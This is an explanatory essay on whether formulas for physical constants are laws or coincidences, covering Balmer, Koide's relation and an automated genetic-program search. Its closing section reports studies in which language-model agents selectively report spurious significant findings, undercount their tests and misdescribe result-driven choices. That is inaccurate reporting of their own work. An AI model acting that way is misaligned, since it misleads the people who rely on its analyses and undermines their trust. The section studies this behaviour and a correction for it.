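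Planets around other stars offer a way to avoid the argument. Astronomers use a generalized rule in which each orbital period is a constant multiple of the one before, fitting the starting period and the multiple separately for each star. The rule predicts another planet wherever the known planets leave a gap in the sequence. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched three and a half years of Kepler space telescope data for 97 planets that other astronomers had predicted in 56 systems. They found five candidates near the predicted periods, fewer than they expected, and one more signal that the rule had not predicted. They called the rule's predictive power questionable. Their analysis also suggested that the rule predicts too many pairs of planets with periods in a ratio of about 3 to 2.

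The missing planets might still exist. Kepler detects a planet only if it passes in front of its star and blocks enough light, so it misses small planets and those with tilted orbits. In *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions*, Bovaird, Lineweaver and Jacobsen (2014) tried to allow for the tilt. They predicted 228 further planets in 151 systems and selected the 77 most likely to cross their stars. They expected astronomers to detect only about 15% of these, or roughly 12. At such a low expected rate, failing to find one predicted planet is hardly evidence against the rule. Astronomers also can't judge whether a few detections support it unless they know how many planets they would find at periods chosen at random.

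### Balmer's formula for hydrogen

In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer published a formula for the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits:

wavelength = B × m²/(m² − 4), with B = 364.56 nanometres

Balmer had no theory of why hydrogen emits light at particular wavelengths. He looked for a common factor in the wavelengths of four lines that Anders Ångström had measured.

| m | m²/(m² − 4) | Formula (nm) | Ångström's measurement (nm) |
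|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/5 | 656.208 | 656.210 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 486.080 | 486.074 |
| 5 | 25/21 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
| 6 | 9/8 | 410.13 | 410.12 |

The largest difference between Balmer's formula and the measured wavelengths is about 1 part in 40,000. Because Balmer adjusted the constant B to fit the data, only three of the four matches count as evidence. A measurement accurate to 0.01 nanometres distinguishes about 15,000 wavelengths of visible light, so stating three wavelengths takes about 42 bits. Stating the formula takes about 27 bits under Desmond's scoring rule. The formula therefore saves 14 or 15 bits, so Balmer would have had to try many thousands of equally simple formulas to expect such a match by chance.

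Unlike a formula for a single constant, Balmer's formula also made predictions, because each new value of m gives a new wavelength. With m = 7, Balmer calculated a fifth line at 396.97 nanometres, but he did not know whether it existed. A colleague then told him that astronomers had already measured this line and several more in the light of white stars. These lines fitted the formula closely without any change to B.

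Replacing the 4, which is 2², with other squares gave new series of lines. With 3², and B/4 as the common unit, the first line should lie in the infrared at about 1,875 nanometres, and Friedrich Paschen found it in 1908. With 1², the lines lie in the ultraviolet, where Theodore Lyman found them.

For 28 years the formula remained physical numerology. In 1913 Niels Bohr derived it from a model in which an electron can occupy only certain orbits around the nucleus. The model also gave the constant B in terms of the electron's charge, its mass and Planck's constant, all of which physicists had measured in other experiments. Bohr's result differed from the spectral value by about 6%, within the uncertainty of those measurements.

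Bohr soon used his theory to assign one group of spectral lines to helium atoms that had lost an electron, although other physicists had attributed them to hydrogen. In the simplest version of his model, the constant for these helium atoms should be exactly four times that for hydrogen. Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied that the nucleus also moves slightly, by different amounts in hydrogen and helium, and that correcting for this motion changes the predicted ratio to 4.00163.

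Balmer's formula is not exact either. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found in 1887 that a hydrogen line that looked single was a close pair. Arnold Sommerfeld explained the splitting in 1916 by adding relativity to Bohr's model, and introduced the fine-structure constant to describe its size. A small discrepancy therefore does not prove that a formula is spurious. Lenz's and Wyler's formulas also miss by small amounts, but no theory explains their discrepancies.

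### Why π⁵ appears in the law of heat radiation

Planck's derivation of the number 2π⁵/15 shows what a convincing explanation of an odd-looking constant contains. A perfectly black surface at absolute temperature T radiates a power of σT⁴ per square metre. Josef Stefan inferred the fourth power from experiments in 1879, and Ludwig Boltzmann later derived it, but physicists could still find σ only by measurement. Max Planck's theory of 1900 gives

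σ = (2π⁵/15) × k⁴/(h³c²)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. Every part of the factor has a source:

1. Planck's law gives the power radiated at each frequency ν as (2πhν³/c²)/(e^(hν/kT) − 1). The 2 counts the two polarizations of light, and the π comes from adding up all the directions in which light can leave the surface.
2. Adding up all the frequencies, with x = hν/kT, gives 2πk⁴T⁴/(h³c²) multiplied by the integral of x³/(eˣ − 1) from zero to infinity.
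3. The fraction 1/(eˣ − 1) is the sum of e^(−x), e^(−2x), e^(−3x) and so on. Multiplied by x³ and integrated, the nth term gives 6/n⁴.
4. The sum 1 + 1/2⁴ + 1/3⁴ + … equals π⁴/90, as Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century. Multiplying by 6 gives π⁴/15.
5. Multiplying by 2π gives 2π⁵/15, or 40.8026.

Changing the 15 to 14 would require a mistake in one of these steps, whereas Eddington could change 136 to 137 by reinterpreting a principle. A searcher who valued only short formulas would have chosen wrongly, because 6π⁵ is shorter than 2π⁵/15 but has no known explanation.

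Planck's theory also predicted numbers outside the study of heat. Planck calculated h and k from two measurements of radiation, then used k to calculate the electron's charge as 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the electrical units of the time. J. J. Thomson had measured 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The modern value is 4.80 × 10⁻¹⁰, so Planck's calculation was within about 2%, while Thomson's measurement was about a third too high.

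### Koide's relation among the lepton masses

The electron, the muon and the tau carry the same electric charge but have very different masses, and the Standard Model does not predict any of them. At the end of 1981, Yoshio Koide was working on models in which these particles consist of smaller ones, and he came across the relation

(mₑ + m_μ + m_τ) / (√mₑ + √m_μ + √m_τ)² = 2/3

The left side would be 1/3 if the three masses were equal and would approach 1 if one were far larger than the others, so 2/3 is halfway between the extremes. Robert Foot later restated the relation geometrically. If the three square roots are the coordinates of an arrow in space, the arrow makes an angle of exactly 45 degrees with the line on which all three coordinates are equal.

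Physicists already knew the electron and muon masses precisely, and putting them into the relation gives a quadratic equation for the square root of the tau's mass. One solution gives a mass of 3.3 MeV, far too small for the tau, and the other gives 1776.97 MeV. (An MeV is a unit of mass used for light particles.) The measured mass at the time was 1784.2 MeV, more than two standard deviations higher (Rivero and Gsponer, 2008, *The strange formula of Dr. Koide*). In 1983 Koide published a version with a correction that made it fit the measurement.

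The correction turned out to be unnecessary. In 1992 an experiment in Beijing measured the tau's mass as 1776.9 MeV, and later measurements have stayed close to this value. *Charged-Lepton Koide Geometry from a Green-Dressed Compact Family Cycle* (Shulga, 2026) compares the original relation with the 2026 data. The relation predicts 1776.969 MeV, and the measured mass is 1776.93 ± 0.09 MeV, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations.

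A competing formula from the same period did worse. In 1979 Asim Barut proposed that the muon's and tau's masses are the electron's mass multiplied by 1 + (3/2)(1/α)S, where S is 1 for the muon and 1 + 2⁴ = 17 for the tau. This gives 1786.2 MeV for the tau, much closer than Koide's figure to the measurement of the early 1980s. A program that ranked the two formulas by their fit to the tau's mass at that time would have chosen Barut's. His figure differs from today's measurement by more than 9 MeV, or about 100 standard deviations. Even in the early 1980s, the formula's muon mass was 0.1% too low, so the formula could only have been an approximation.

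#### How much the prediction counts for

If no law connects the masses, the later measurement of the tau's mass could have landed anywhere the earlier data allowed. The earlier uncertainty was about 3 MeV, so the chance of landing within 0.09 MeV of Koide's figure was less than 1 in 500. This agreement is much better evidence for a law than the original match. With the earlier tau mass of 1784.2 MeV, the left side of the relation differed from 2/3 by about 0.0004. A random value between 1/3 and 1 has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of falling that close to either 1/2 or 2/3, so anyone who tried a few hundred combinations of the three masses could have expected to find a match that good.

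With today's measurements, the chance that a single combination would match by accident is about 1 in 33,000. Roskies's program tried hundreds of times that many formulas in 1971, so a research agent that found the relation now from the published masses would deserve much less credit than Koide, who published it before the more accurate measurements arrived.

The 1-in-500 figure applies to a single formula chosen in advance, but Koide's relation is famous because it succeeded. If physicists had published several hundred equally precise predictions of the tau's mass, spread over the range that the early data allowed, one success would be unsurprising. Nobody has counted all such predictions, but at least one, Barut's formula, failed.

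#### Pole masses and running masses

Another objection is that the relation uses pole masses rather than running masses. The pole mass is the mass of a free particle, which experiments measure. The running mass depends on the energy at which physicists define it, because a charged particle constantly interacts with the electromagnetic field around it. A theory that explains particle masses would usually fix them at very high energies, so a simple relation should hold for the running masses at those energies.

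Koide's relation holds for pole masses. Shulga cites a calculation that the left side shifts by about 0.2% when physicists use running masses at the energy of the Z boson's mass. That shift is more than 200 times the uncertainty that the measured tau mass leaves in the relation. If the masses obeyed the relation exactly at high energy, the measured masses would normally not satisfy it, because of electromagnetic corrections.

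Multiplying all three masses by the same factor leaves Koide's relation unchanged, so the electromagnetic correction disturbs it only through the part that grows with the logarithm of each particle's mass. In 2009, Yukinari Sumino proposed that a new force, carried by very heavy particles, acts differently on electrons, muons and taus. This force would produce a correction of the same form and opposite sign, cancelling that part, so the relation would hold for the pole masses.

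The proposal shows that the objection does not rule out an explanation of Koide's relation, but the explanation becomes more complicated. The cancellation works only if the new force's strength, measured in the same way as α, is about four times α. Sumino suggested that this ratio could arise if the new force and the weak force have a common origin at high energy. Experiments have not found the particles that would carry the new force, so the main evidence for the mechanism is still the relation it is meant to explain.

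#### Similar relations and incomplete derivations

If Koide's relation reflected a general principle, it might also apply to quarks. Rivero and Gsponer tried several combinations, taking some of the quark masses from a version of Barut's formula. The down, strange and bottom quarks satisfied the relation to 2.7%, while the up, charm and top quarks missed it by about 28%. For all six quarks, using masses from experiment, the square of the summed square roots divided by the sum of the masses was 1.572. Koide's relation requires 1.5, so the six quarks satisfy it to about 5%. In a footnote, Rivero and Gsponer point out that 1.572 is much closer to π/2 (1.571), which they say shows how easily a measured number can agree with a beautiful one.

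The lepton masses contain a second, even closer coincidence. The 45-degree angle leaves the arrow free to rotate around the central line, and the ratio of the electron and muon masses fixes its position. Shulga calculates the absolute value of this second angle as 0.222222047 radians, which differs from 2/9 by about eight parts in ten million. A random number has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling so close to a fraction with a denominator of 9 or less. A searcher could have expressed the angle in other ways, or compared it with fractions of π, but this match would become likely only with many such choices.

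As an exact law, however, 2/9 fails by about 450 standard deviations, because experimenters have measured the electron and muon masses so precisely. Shulga does not consider this a refutation, but proposes that a complete theory would correct the mass ratio by about 1 part in 100,000. Shulga's theory does not yet supply that correction, whereas Sommerfeld's did supply one for the hydrogen lines. Until someone calculates the correction independently, it can be set to whatever value fits the data.

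Shulga's model also does not explain why the first angle should be 45 degrees. It represents the three masses as samples of a wave on a small hidden circle and obtains Koide's relation by assuming that two parts of the wave have equal size. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is mathematically equivalent to the relation. The factor 2/9 comes from a sum over vibrations of the circle, but it is multiplied by an unknown coefficient that has to be set to 1. Planck's derivation of 2π⁵/15 has no such coefficient.

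A more precise measurement of the tau mass could still rule out Koide's relation. If experimenters reduced the uncertainty from 0.09 to 0.01 MeV and the central value stayed at 1776.93 MeV, the relation would miss by about four standard deviations. If the central value moved to 1776.97 MeV instead, the formula Koide published more than 40 years earlier would have correctly predicted almost one more digit.

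## An automated search of the Standard Model constants

Koide worked on three masses by hand. In 2025 Chekanov and Kjellerstrand ran a genetic program on 19 constants and collected about 530,000 relations. At first they regarded nearly all as coincidences, but two months later they argued that a selected group was probably not coincidental. They published their code, their formulas and a test on random numbers, so readers can check their reasoning.

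Sergei Chekanov, a particle physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, had the idea for the search. Håkan Kjellerstrand, an independent programmer, wrote the software, as he recounts in *Picat used in paper in High Energy Physics and Symbolic Regression* (2025).

### How the program searched

The 19 numbers were π, the inverse of the fine-structure constant, the strength of the strong force, the four CKM parameters, and the masses of the six quarks, the three charged leptons and the W, Z and Higgs bosons. In each run, the program took one number as its target and one or two others as inputs. Each target has 18 possible single inputs and 153 pairs, or 171 combinations. Trying them all for 19 targets takes 3,249 runs, the number Chekanov and Kjellerstrand report.

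The program could combine the inputs with the whole numbers from 1 to 10, using the four basic operations, square roots, second to fourth powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. It accepted any formula that came within one standard deviation of the target and treated the central value of each input as exact. The runs took about 15,000 hours of processor time. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand published the journal version that November. It reports about 40,000 hours and more than a million relations for each of two sets of inputs, one with physical units and one without.

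To sort the output, they gave each formula a rank, which is the sum of the following values:

| Part of the formula | Value |
|---|---|
| Measured constant or π | 1 |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 2 |
| Addition or subtraction | 3 |
| Multiplication or division | 4 |
| Square root or power | 5 |
| Exponential, logarithm or trigonometric function | 6 |

The formula π − 2 therefore has rank 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and ln π has rank 7. A lower rank means a simpler formula, but ranks are not measured in bits, so a rank does not translate into a probability.

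Chekanov and Kjellerstrand tested the program on 4π³ + π² + π and on a published relation that gives the Higgs mass as the square root of the product of the Z and top quark masses. The mass relation misses by about twice the allowed error. The program found both in special test runs. Since both relations may well be coincidences, the tests show that the program can find close matches, but not that it can distinguish a physical law from a coincidence.

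### Why the CP phase attracted so many formulas

The search produced eight formulas of rank 6 or 7, six of them for the CKM phase, 1.147 ± 0.026. The table gives each mass divided by the mass of the ρ meson.

| Formula for the phase | Rank | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + muon mass | 6 | 1.136 |
| π − 2 | 6 | 1.142 |
| muon mass / strength of the strong force | 6 | 1.155 |
| exp(muon mass) | 7 | 1.146 |
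| ln π | 7 | 1.145 |
| tau mass / 2 | 7 | 1.146 |

The next formulas appear at rank 10, where nearly half of the 84 listed are for the phase. No formula up to that rank gives the mass of the electron, muon or tau.

The tolerance explains much of this difference, because the phase's window is about 75 times as wide as the tau's. The phase's size also matters, because the values of simple formulas cluster around 1. The up quark's mass has an even larger relative uncertainty, 3.2%, but its ratio to the ρ meson's mass is 0.0028, far from 1, and only two of the listed formulas match it.

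Many of the formulas for the phase are also the same formula written differently. The program rejected any expression that left out one of its inputs, so when it had to relate the phase to the muon and bottom quark masses, it returned 1 + muon mass, with the 1 written as the bottom quark mass divided by itself. At least 17 of the rank-10 formulas are 1 + muon mass with the 1 written in this way. Others are π − 2 with a very small mass added or subtracted. The 530,000 relations therefore contain far fewer than 530,000 independent matches.

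Chekanov and Kjellerstrand also repeated the search with masses divided by that of the φ meson, another short-lived particle. With this divisor, exp(muon mass) is 1.109 and no longer fits the phase.

The search found no constants or functions that recurred systematically among the simplest formulas. The journal version kept the judgement that most of the solutions "represent numerical noise".

### Eight masses from two constants

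By the time the journal version appeared, the same pair had already made a much stronger claim. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand (2025), in *Evidence of Relationships Among Fundamental Constants of the Standard Model*, looked for groups of relations that together give the masses of the six quarks and the W and Z bosons. They selected the relations by four rules:

1. Both sides must have the same units. Only about one in eight of the earlier relations among masses with units passed this test.
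2. Every mass must fall to zero if the Higgs mass does, as the Standard Model requires.
3. The simplest formula wins, but a slightly longer one may replace it if it reuses a constant that already appears elsewhere in the group.
4. If no acceptable formula exists for a mass, the searcher loosens the tolerance and tries again.

They also discarded formulas that multiply one mass by a plain fraction to get another, because there are so many fractions that such matches are common.

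One resulting system calculates all eight masses directly from the Higgs mass. For example, the strange quark's mass is the Higgs mass times θ₁₃/5, where θ₁₃ is the smallest CKM angle. The system needs three other measured constants and has a total rank of 149. Similar systems based on the top, W and Z masses had total ranks of 142, 142 and 141.

An even simpler result was a chain of formulas that starts from the electron mass and calculates each mass from the one before it, using only π, whole numbers and the phase δ. Its total rank is 118. Each formula works when it uses the measured value of the previous mass, but the chain fails when each formula uses the calculated value instead. The table gives the masses in MeV for both the original chain and a repaired version, calculated from the published formulas.

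| Mass | Original formula | Original chain | Repaired chain | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | electron × (π + 1) | 2.12 | 2.19 | 2.16 ± 0.07 |
| Down | up × (δ + 1) | 4.54 | 4.70 | 4.70 ± 0.07 |
| Strange | down × (6π + 1) | 90.2 | 93.8 | 93.5 ± 0.8 |
| Charm | strange × (4π + 1) | 1,224 | 1,272 | 1,273.0 ± 4.6 |
| Bottom | charm × (π + 1/7) | 4,019 | 4,179 | 4,183 ± 7 |
| Top | bottom × π(π + 10) | 165,918 | 172,548 | 172,560 ± 310 |
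| W | top / (δ + 1) | 77,279 | 80,363 | 80,369.2 ± 13.3 |
| Z | W × δ cos(δ − 1) | 87,683 | 91,189 | 91,188.0 ± 2.0 |

Chekanov and Kjellerstrand give the original chain's Z mass as 87,827 MeV, slightly higher than the printed formulas yield with δ = 1.147. Either value differs from the measured mass by more than 1,600 standard deviations. They attribute the discrepancy to small errors that accumulate along the chain. Adjusting δ could not have corrected the W mass, because the chain multiplies by δ + 1 at the down quark and divides by it at the W, so δ cancels.

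They therefore searched again, feeding each calculated mass into the next formula and letting δ vary within its experimental range. The new search replaced π + 1 with 4√δ and 6π + 1 with 9 tan δ. With δ = 1.1471, all eight masses agree with experiment, at a total rank of 126.

In the repaired chain, changing the phase δ by only 0.0001 moves the Z mass by about 35 MeV. To keep the Z mass within its 2 MeV uncertainty, δ must lie in a window about 4,500 times narrower than its measured range. The phase has therefore become an adjustable parameter, fixed by the Z mass. *Commensurate Structure of Quark and Lepton Mixing* (Barger, 2026) is stricter in a similar case. It uses one CKM entry to fix the parameter ε and calls the agreement with that entry "bookkeeping, not evidence". By that standard, the repaired chain should get no credit for matching the Z mass.

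### The case for a real pattern

Chekanov and Kjellerstrand supported their claim with two tests. The first, a closure test, asked whether the method could recover relations that they had planted. They chose three numbers a, b and c and calculated three more:

d = c√a, e = d(2 + π), f = eb − e

They then gave the program the six values with small uncertainties and no information about the equations. It returned exactly this chain, with a total rank of 32, the lowest of any complete solution. It found no complete system that calculated three of the quantities directly from the fourth, even when individual formulas could have ranks of up to 40. They got the same result with other values and uncertainties, and concluded that if the particle masses form a chain, the method would find it.

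The second test, which they call a random sampling test, measures how simple the formulas would be for masses that follow no law. They made 15 artificial sets of constants by randomly shifting the quark masses, boson masses and CKM parameters by up to 20 to 180 times their uncertainties. The shifts kept light particles light and heavy ones heavy. They also preserved each value's relative uncertainty, so the tolerance was as loose as for the real constants. The program then ran for 5,000 processor hours on each set and produced about 400,000 relations.

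To compare the sets, they multiplied each system's total rank by the number of measured constants it used, not counting the starting mass. The Higgs system scores 149 × 3 = 447 and the original chain scores 118 × 1 = 118, for a total of 565. If a random set lacked one relation, they counted the missing relation as an extra constant.

| Score | Real constants | Mean of random sets | Width of distribution | Probability, assuming a normal curve |
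|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain alone | 118 | 304 | 76 | 0.72% |
| Chain plus Higgs system | 565 | 890 | 125 | 0.46% |

They concluded that the relations were "unlikely to be numerical artifacts" and pointed to an underlying theory. They also counted it in the chain's favour that complete chains of eight relations were harder to find in the random sets than complete Higgs systems.

### What 15 random sets can show

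Testing the whole search on artificial constants was the right approach, but 15 sets are too few for these probabilities. If none of them scored as low as the real constants, the real set has the lowest score of 16, and the count alone can't support a probability below 1 in 16, or about 6%. Even if the true rate were 18%, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 15 artificial sets scored that low.

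The smaller figures depend on the shape of a normal curve far from its centre, where there are no data. Even if the scores follow such a curve, 15 values determine its mean and width only roughly. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the two probabilities to about 1.6% and 1.2%.

A normal curve is also a poor model for this score, because the score jumps with each additional measured constant. A chain of total rank 130 scores 130 with one measured constant, 260 with two and 390 with three. The chance of a score near 118 therefore depends mainly on how often random constants allow a chain with only one measured constant. The average and spread of scores for chains with two or three measured constants are of little use in estimating that chance.

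The choice of score also favours the chain. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand first compared their systems by total rank alone, and the chain's 118 was about a fifth lower than the Higgs system's 149. They use the product only in the random test, where the chain's score is almost four times lower, and they give no theoretical reason for multiplying. In one random set, the Higgs system had a lower total rank than the real Higgs system, with the same number of constants.

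Before settling on the chain, they had also tried separate systems based on the Higgs, top, W and Z masses, and one based on the electron mass that they could not complete. With six structures, the Bonferroni bound raises the chain's 0.72% to about 4%, without counting the many choices within each structure. For example, the chain runs from the up quark to the top in order of mass, but then goes to the W and Z, which are lighter than the top. Kjellerstrand wrote most of the programs that assembled the systems, and Kjellerstrand (2025), in *Our second physics paper using Picat for symbolic regression and data analysis*, mentions the restrictions on the solutions, "which we played a lot with during our experiments". The same post describes another set of equations with consistent units that the pair generated but decided not to use.

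In the random test, the program found a formula linking the Z mass to the Higgs mass in 4 of the 15 random sets, although it had found none for the real masses. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand took this as a sign that such relations are common by chance, and restricted the rest of the test to formulas linking the Z to the W. The choice was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results.

The preference for chains also appears in the random sets. The chain's average score there was 304, and the combined average of 890 implies about 586 for the Higgs system. Neighbouring masses are closer together than the lightest quark and the Higgs, so shorter formulas may be enough to link them.

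Finally, Chekanov and Kjellerstrand did not apply the repair to any random set. They expected the repair to make little difference, so they compared the random sets with the original chain, whose formulas fail when used together. Only the repaired chain reproduces the masses, and a random set could also have benefited from a second search and an adjustable δ.

### Comparing the formulas with the masses

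Description length gives a separate check that needs no random sets. If each mass could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 50 times the one before it, stating all eight ratios to within experimental error takes about 83 bits. The repaired chain's formulas contain 35 symbols of 14 different kinds, not counting the previous mass and the operation that attaches it. The structure term in Desmond's score for these formulas is 35 × log₂ 14, or about 133 bits. Stating δ precisely enough for the Z mass adds another 12 bits.

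The formulas are therefore much longer than the numbers they replace. To be no longer than the numbers, they would have to use at most 2.4 bits per symbol, which is enough to choose among only five symbols.

The closure test was much easier. The uncertainties on its three planted ratios were below 0.02%, so the ratios take about 44 bits to state, while the formulas need only eight symbols, or 24 bits. The program's success when the law was shorter than the data does not show that it can identify a law among quark masses known to only 1% or 3%, where many unrelated formulas fit equally well.

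### Runs that could settle the question

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the search. The simplest improvement would be to fix the rules, the structure and the score in advance, then run many more random sets through every step, including the repair. Counting alone would support the 0.46% figure only if at least 217 random sets produced no equally low score, and running that many would take about 1.1 million processor hours at the original speed. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand acknowledge that the test needs a lot of processor time and suggest using large computing centres.

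Enumerating formulas might take less computation. The chain's formulas contain at most six symbols besides the previous mass, and the program's operations, π, δ and the whole numbers from 1 to 10 give only about 10 million expressions of that length. On Odrzywolek's imaginary calculators, 8% to 49% of expressions had distinct values. If the same is true here and the values follow Odrzywolek's curve, between 11 and 70 should match the ratio of the Z and W masses by chance. In the random sets, the missing relations most often involved the top, W or Z. The genetic program may have missed formulas that existed, and an exhaustive list would show whether it did.

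A rerun should also vary the size of the random changes to the masses. Barger did this for the mass pattern discussed earlier, and the share of random spectra that matched it ranged from 0.06% with large changes to 0.28% with smaller ones. Barger could test 400,000 random spectra because each needed only a short calculation.

Chekanov has since applied a much stricter standard to particle searches. In *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data*, Chekanov and Weik (2026) simulated 100 million experiments to find out how often chance produces a bump in at least one of 28 distributions. They found that a local 5σ excess corresponds to only 2.5σ to 2.8σ globally, and to about 1.5σ with 280 distributions. They consider even the result for 28 distributions too weak to meet the usual 3σ standard for evidence. On the same scale, the probabilities of 0.46% and 0.72% correspond to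 2.6σ and 2.4σ, before any correction for the choice of structure or score.

A more precise measurement of the W mass could also rule out the repaired chain. Once the Z mass has fixed δ, the chain predicts a W mass of about 80,362 MeV, which is 7 MeV below the present central value and within the measurement's uncertainty of 13 MeV.

The chain also requires a phase of 65.7 degrees. Barger's pattern in the mixing data predicts 67.5 to 68 degrees for γ, an angle almost equal to the phase, so a measurement accurate to half a degree would count against at least one of the two proposals. Agreement with 65.7 degrees would only weakly support the chain. The present uncertainty is about 1.5 degrees, so the true phase has about a one in four chance of lying within half a degree of 65.7 even if no law underlies the chain.

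## How language-model agents select and defend their findings

Chekanov and Kjellerstrand used a program to search for matches, but they chose the targets, decided when a group of formulas was good enough and argued for the result themselves. A language-model agent can do all of this. It sees how each attempt came out before choosing the next, and it decides when to stop, which result to report and how to justify it. Any of these decisions can depend on how good a match looks, and the agent may leave all of them out of its final report.

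Most of the evidence on how agents select and defend findings comes from statistical analysis, where an agent looks for an effect in a table of data, rather than from searches for formulas that match physical constants. As a matter of arithmetic, an agent that reports the best of many attempts will produce close matches by chance more often than one that tests a single formula. An agent that miscounts its regressions will probably also miscount its formulas. The error rates measured in statistical analysis do not apply to formula searches, because they depend on the model, the wording of the request and the number of analyses that the data allow.

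### False findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often agents report effects that do not exist. They simulated trials of an invented job-support scheme, each with 2,000 participants. A random half received support, and each data set included nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after 6 and 12 months. The scheme had no effect on any outcome. Four agents each analysed 100 of these data sets, with instructions to explore the data, provide "one compelling, defensible finding", and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding and the alternatives they had considered.

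| Agent | Reports with a significant finding (p ≤ 5%) | Median number of tests counted in those reports | Share of those reports that open with no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% |

A test fixed in advance would give a significant result in about 5% of data sets without an effect. The tests that GPT-6-Luna chose were sound, since they gave false positives in 4.1% to 5.9% of new data sets of this kind. The excess significant results came from choosing which test to report. A program that always reported the smallest p-value among the nine outcomes at the two dates would find a significant result at most 60% of the time, so an agent that reaches 98% must also be choosing among subgroups or versions of the analysis.

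Claude Opus 5.5 counted the most tests and reported the fewest false findings. The number of distinct attempts is enough to estimate the chance of a false match in a mechanical search that always keeps the closest match, but the estimate for an agent also requires knowing how it decides what to report.

The wording of the request also affects what agents conclude. For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected about 5,000 analyses from agents running on four older models. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and varied the attitude that the prompt gave the agent. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the data set, with the prompt that most strongly encouraged a search for confirmation than with the most sceptical prompt. Support also shifted among the runs that passed an audit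 by another AI. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference than telling the agent to look for support. This suggests that asking an agent to find the formula behind the CKM phase is riskier than asking it whether there is one, although nobody tested this on constants.

### The replay correction

Researchers can reset an agent and run it again on different data, which they cannot do with a person who has already seen the results. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result:

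1. The agent analyses the full data and reports one analysis with a p-value of p.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's final code on each one. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the code gives a p-value of p or less, and the rest.
3. They reset the agent, give it the original prompt with one of the subsamples, and record whether it chooses the same analysis. They repeat this for hundreds of subsamples.
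4. They calculate how often the agent made the same choice on the favourable subsamples (a₁) and on the rest (a₀).
5. The corrected p-value is p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

If no effect exists, a valid p-value is at most p with probability p. The denominator is therefore the overall chance that the agent chooses this analysis, and the numerator is the chance that it chooses the analysis and gets a result this strong. When a₁ equals a₀, the choice did not depend on the result, and the p-value stays the same. The corrected p-value divided by the original is the selection multiplier, which is how many times as often the agent chooses the analysis when the result looks favourable as it does overall.

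One test used data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. When asked for the most statistically compelling finding, GPT-6-Luna reported that the raise had added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. The model was then run on about 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants, and it chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the rest. The corrected p-value is 0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072), or 0.043, which is 1.72 times the reported value.

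Selection was much stronger in the simulated trials. GPT-6-Luna repeated its original choice in about 10% of the favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of the rest, and the median multiplier was 19. The correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it also missed some real effects. When the researchers made the scheme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in about half of the trials, compared with 79% for a test of employment fixed in advance. For a rise of 9.6 points, the figures were 88% and 99%.

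The method assumes that the researcher writes the prompt without looking at the data and does not revise it afterwards. It also assumes that the data consist of independent units, such as people or restaurants, which rules out most time series. Finally, it assumes that the agent's preference for favourable results is about the same on small subsamples as on the full data.

The agent must repeat its original analysis often enough for the method to give an estimate, and an open-ended request can make any particular choice rare. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna never repeated its original choice, so the method gave no estimate. The agent must also describe its analysis truthfully and recognise when two descriptions match. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent" and recommend that a stronger model check a weaker agent's matches.

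The method fails at the second step when an agent searches for a formula for one constant, because a single measured value has no subsamples. Researchers could draw new values of the CKM phase from within its measurement error, but this would show only whether the agent chooses π − 2 again when the measurement shifts slightly, not how often it finds an equally good formula for a number that no law determines.

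### Why an agent's own correction fails

Agents often apply a Bonferroni-type correction without being asked. In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings and the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. But none of them submitted the corrected p-value as the result, and it appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of their reports of significant findings.

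Putting the corrected value first would not solve the problem, because the agents count only the tests they ran. A valid correction must cover every analysis the agent would have reported if the data had come out differently. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay correction gave 0.053. When the researchers reran the agent on subsamples, it counted from 6 to 194 tests, and at least a quarter of the runs chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the agent's list was too short for a valid correction, even though correcting for it made the finding nonsignificant.

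A count of the formulas an agent tried can mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent tries ten expressions, finds that π − 2 matches the phase, and stops. Its log accurately records ten attempts. But if those ten had failed, the agent would probably have tried the rest of the 484 expressions and then added logarithms, so ten is far too low a number for estimating how often it would find a match by chance.

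An agent's explanation of its choice is not reliable. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agent ran the same regression on six survey questions and described this in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then chose the question with the clearest negative estimate. The replays gave a multiplier of 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

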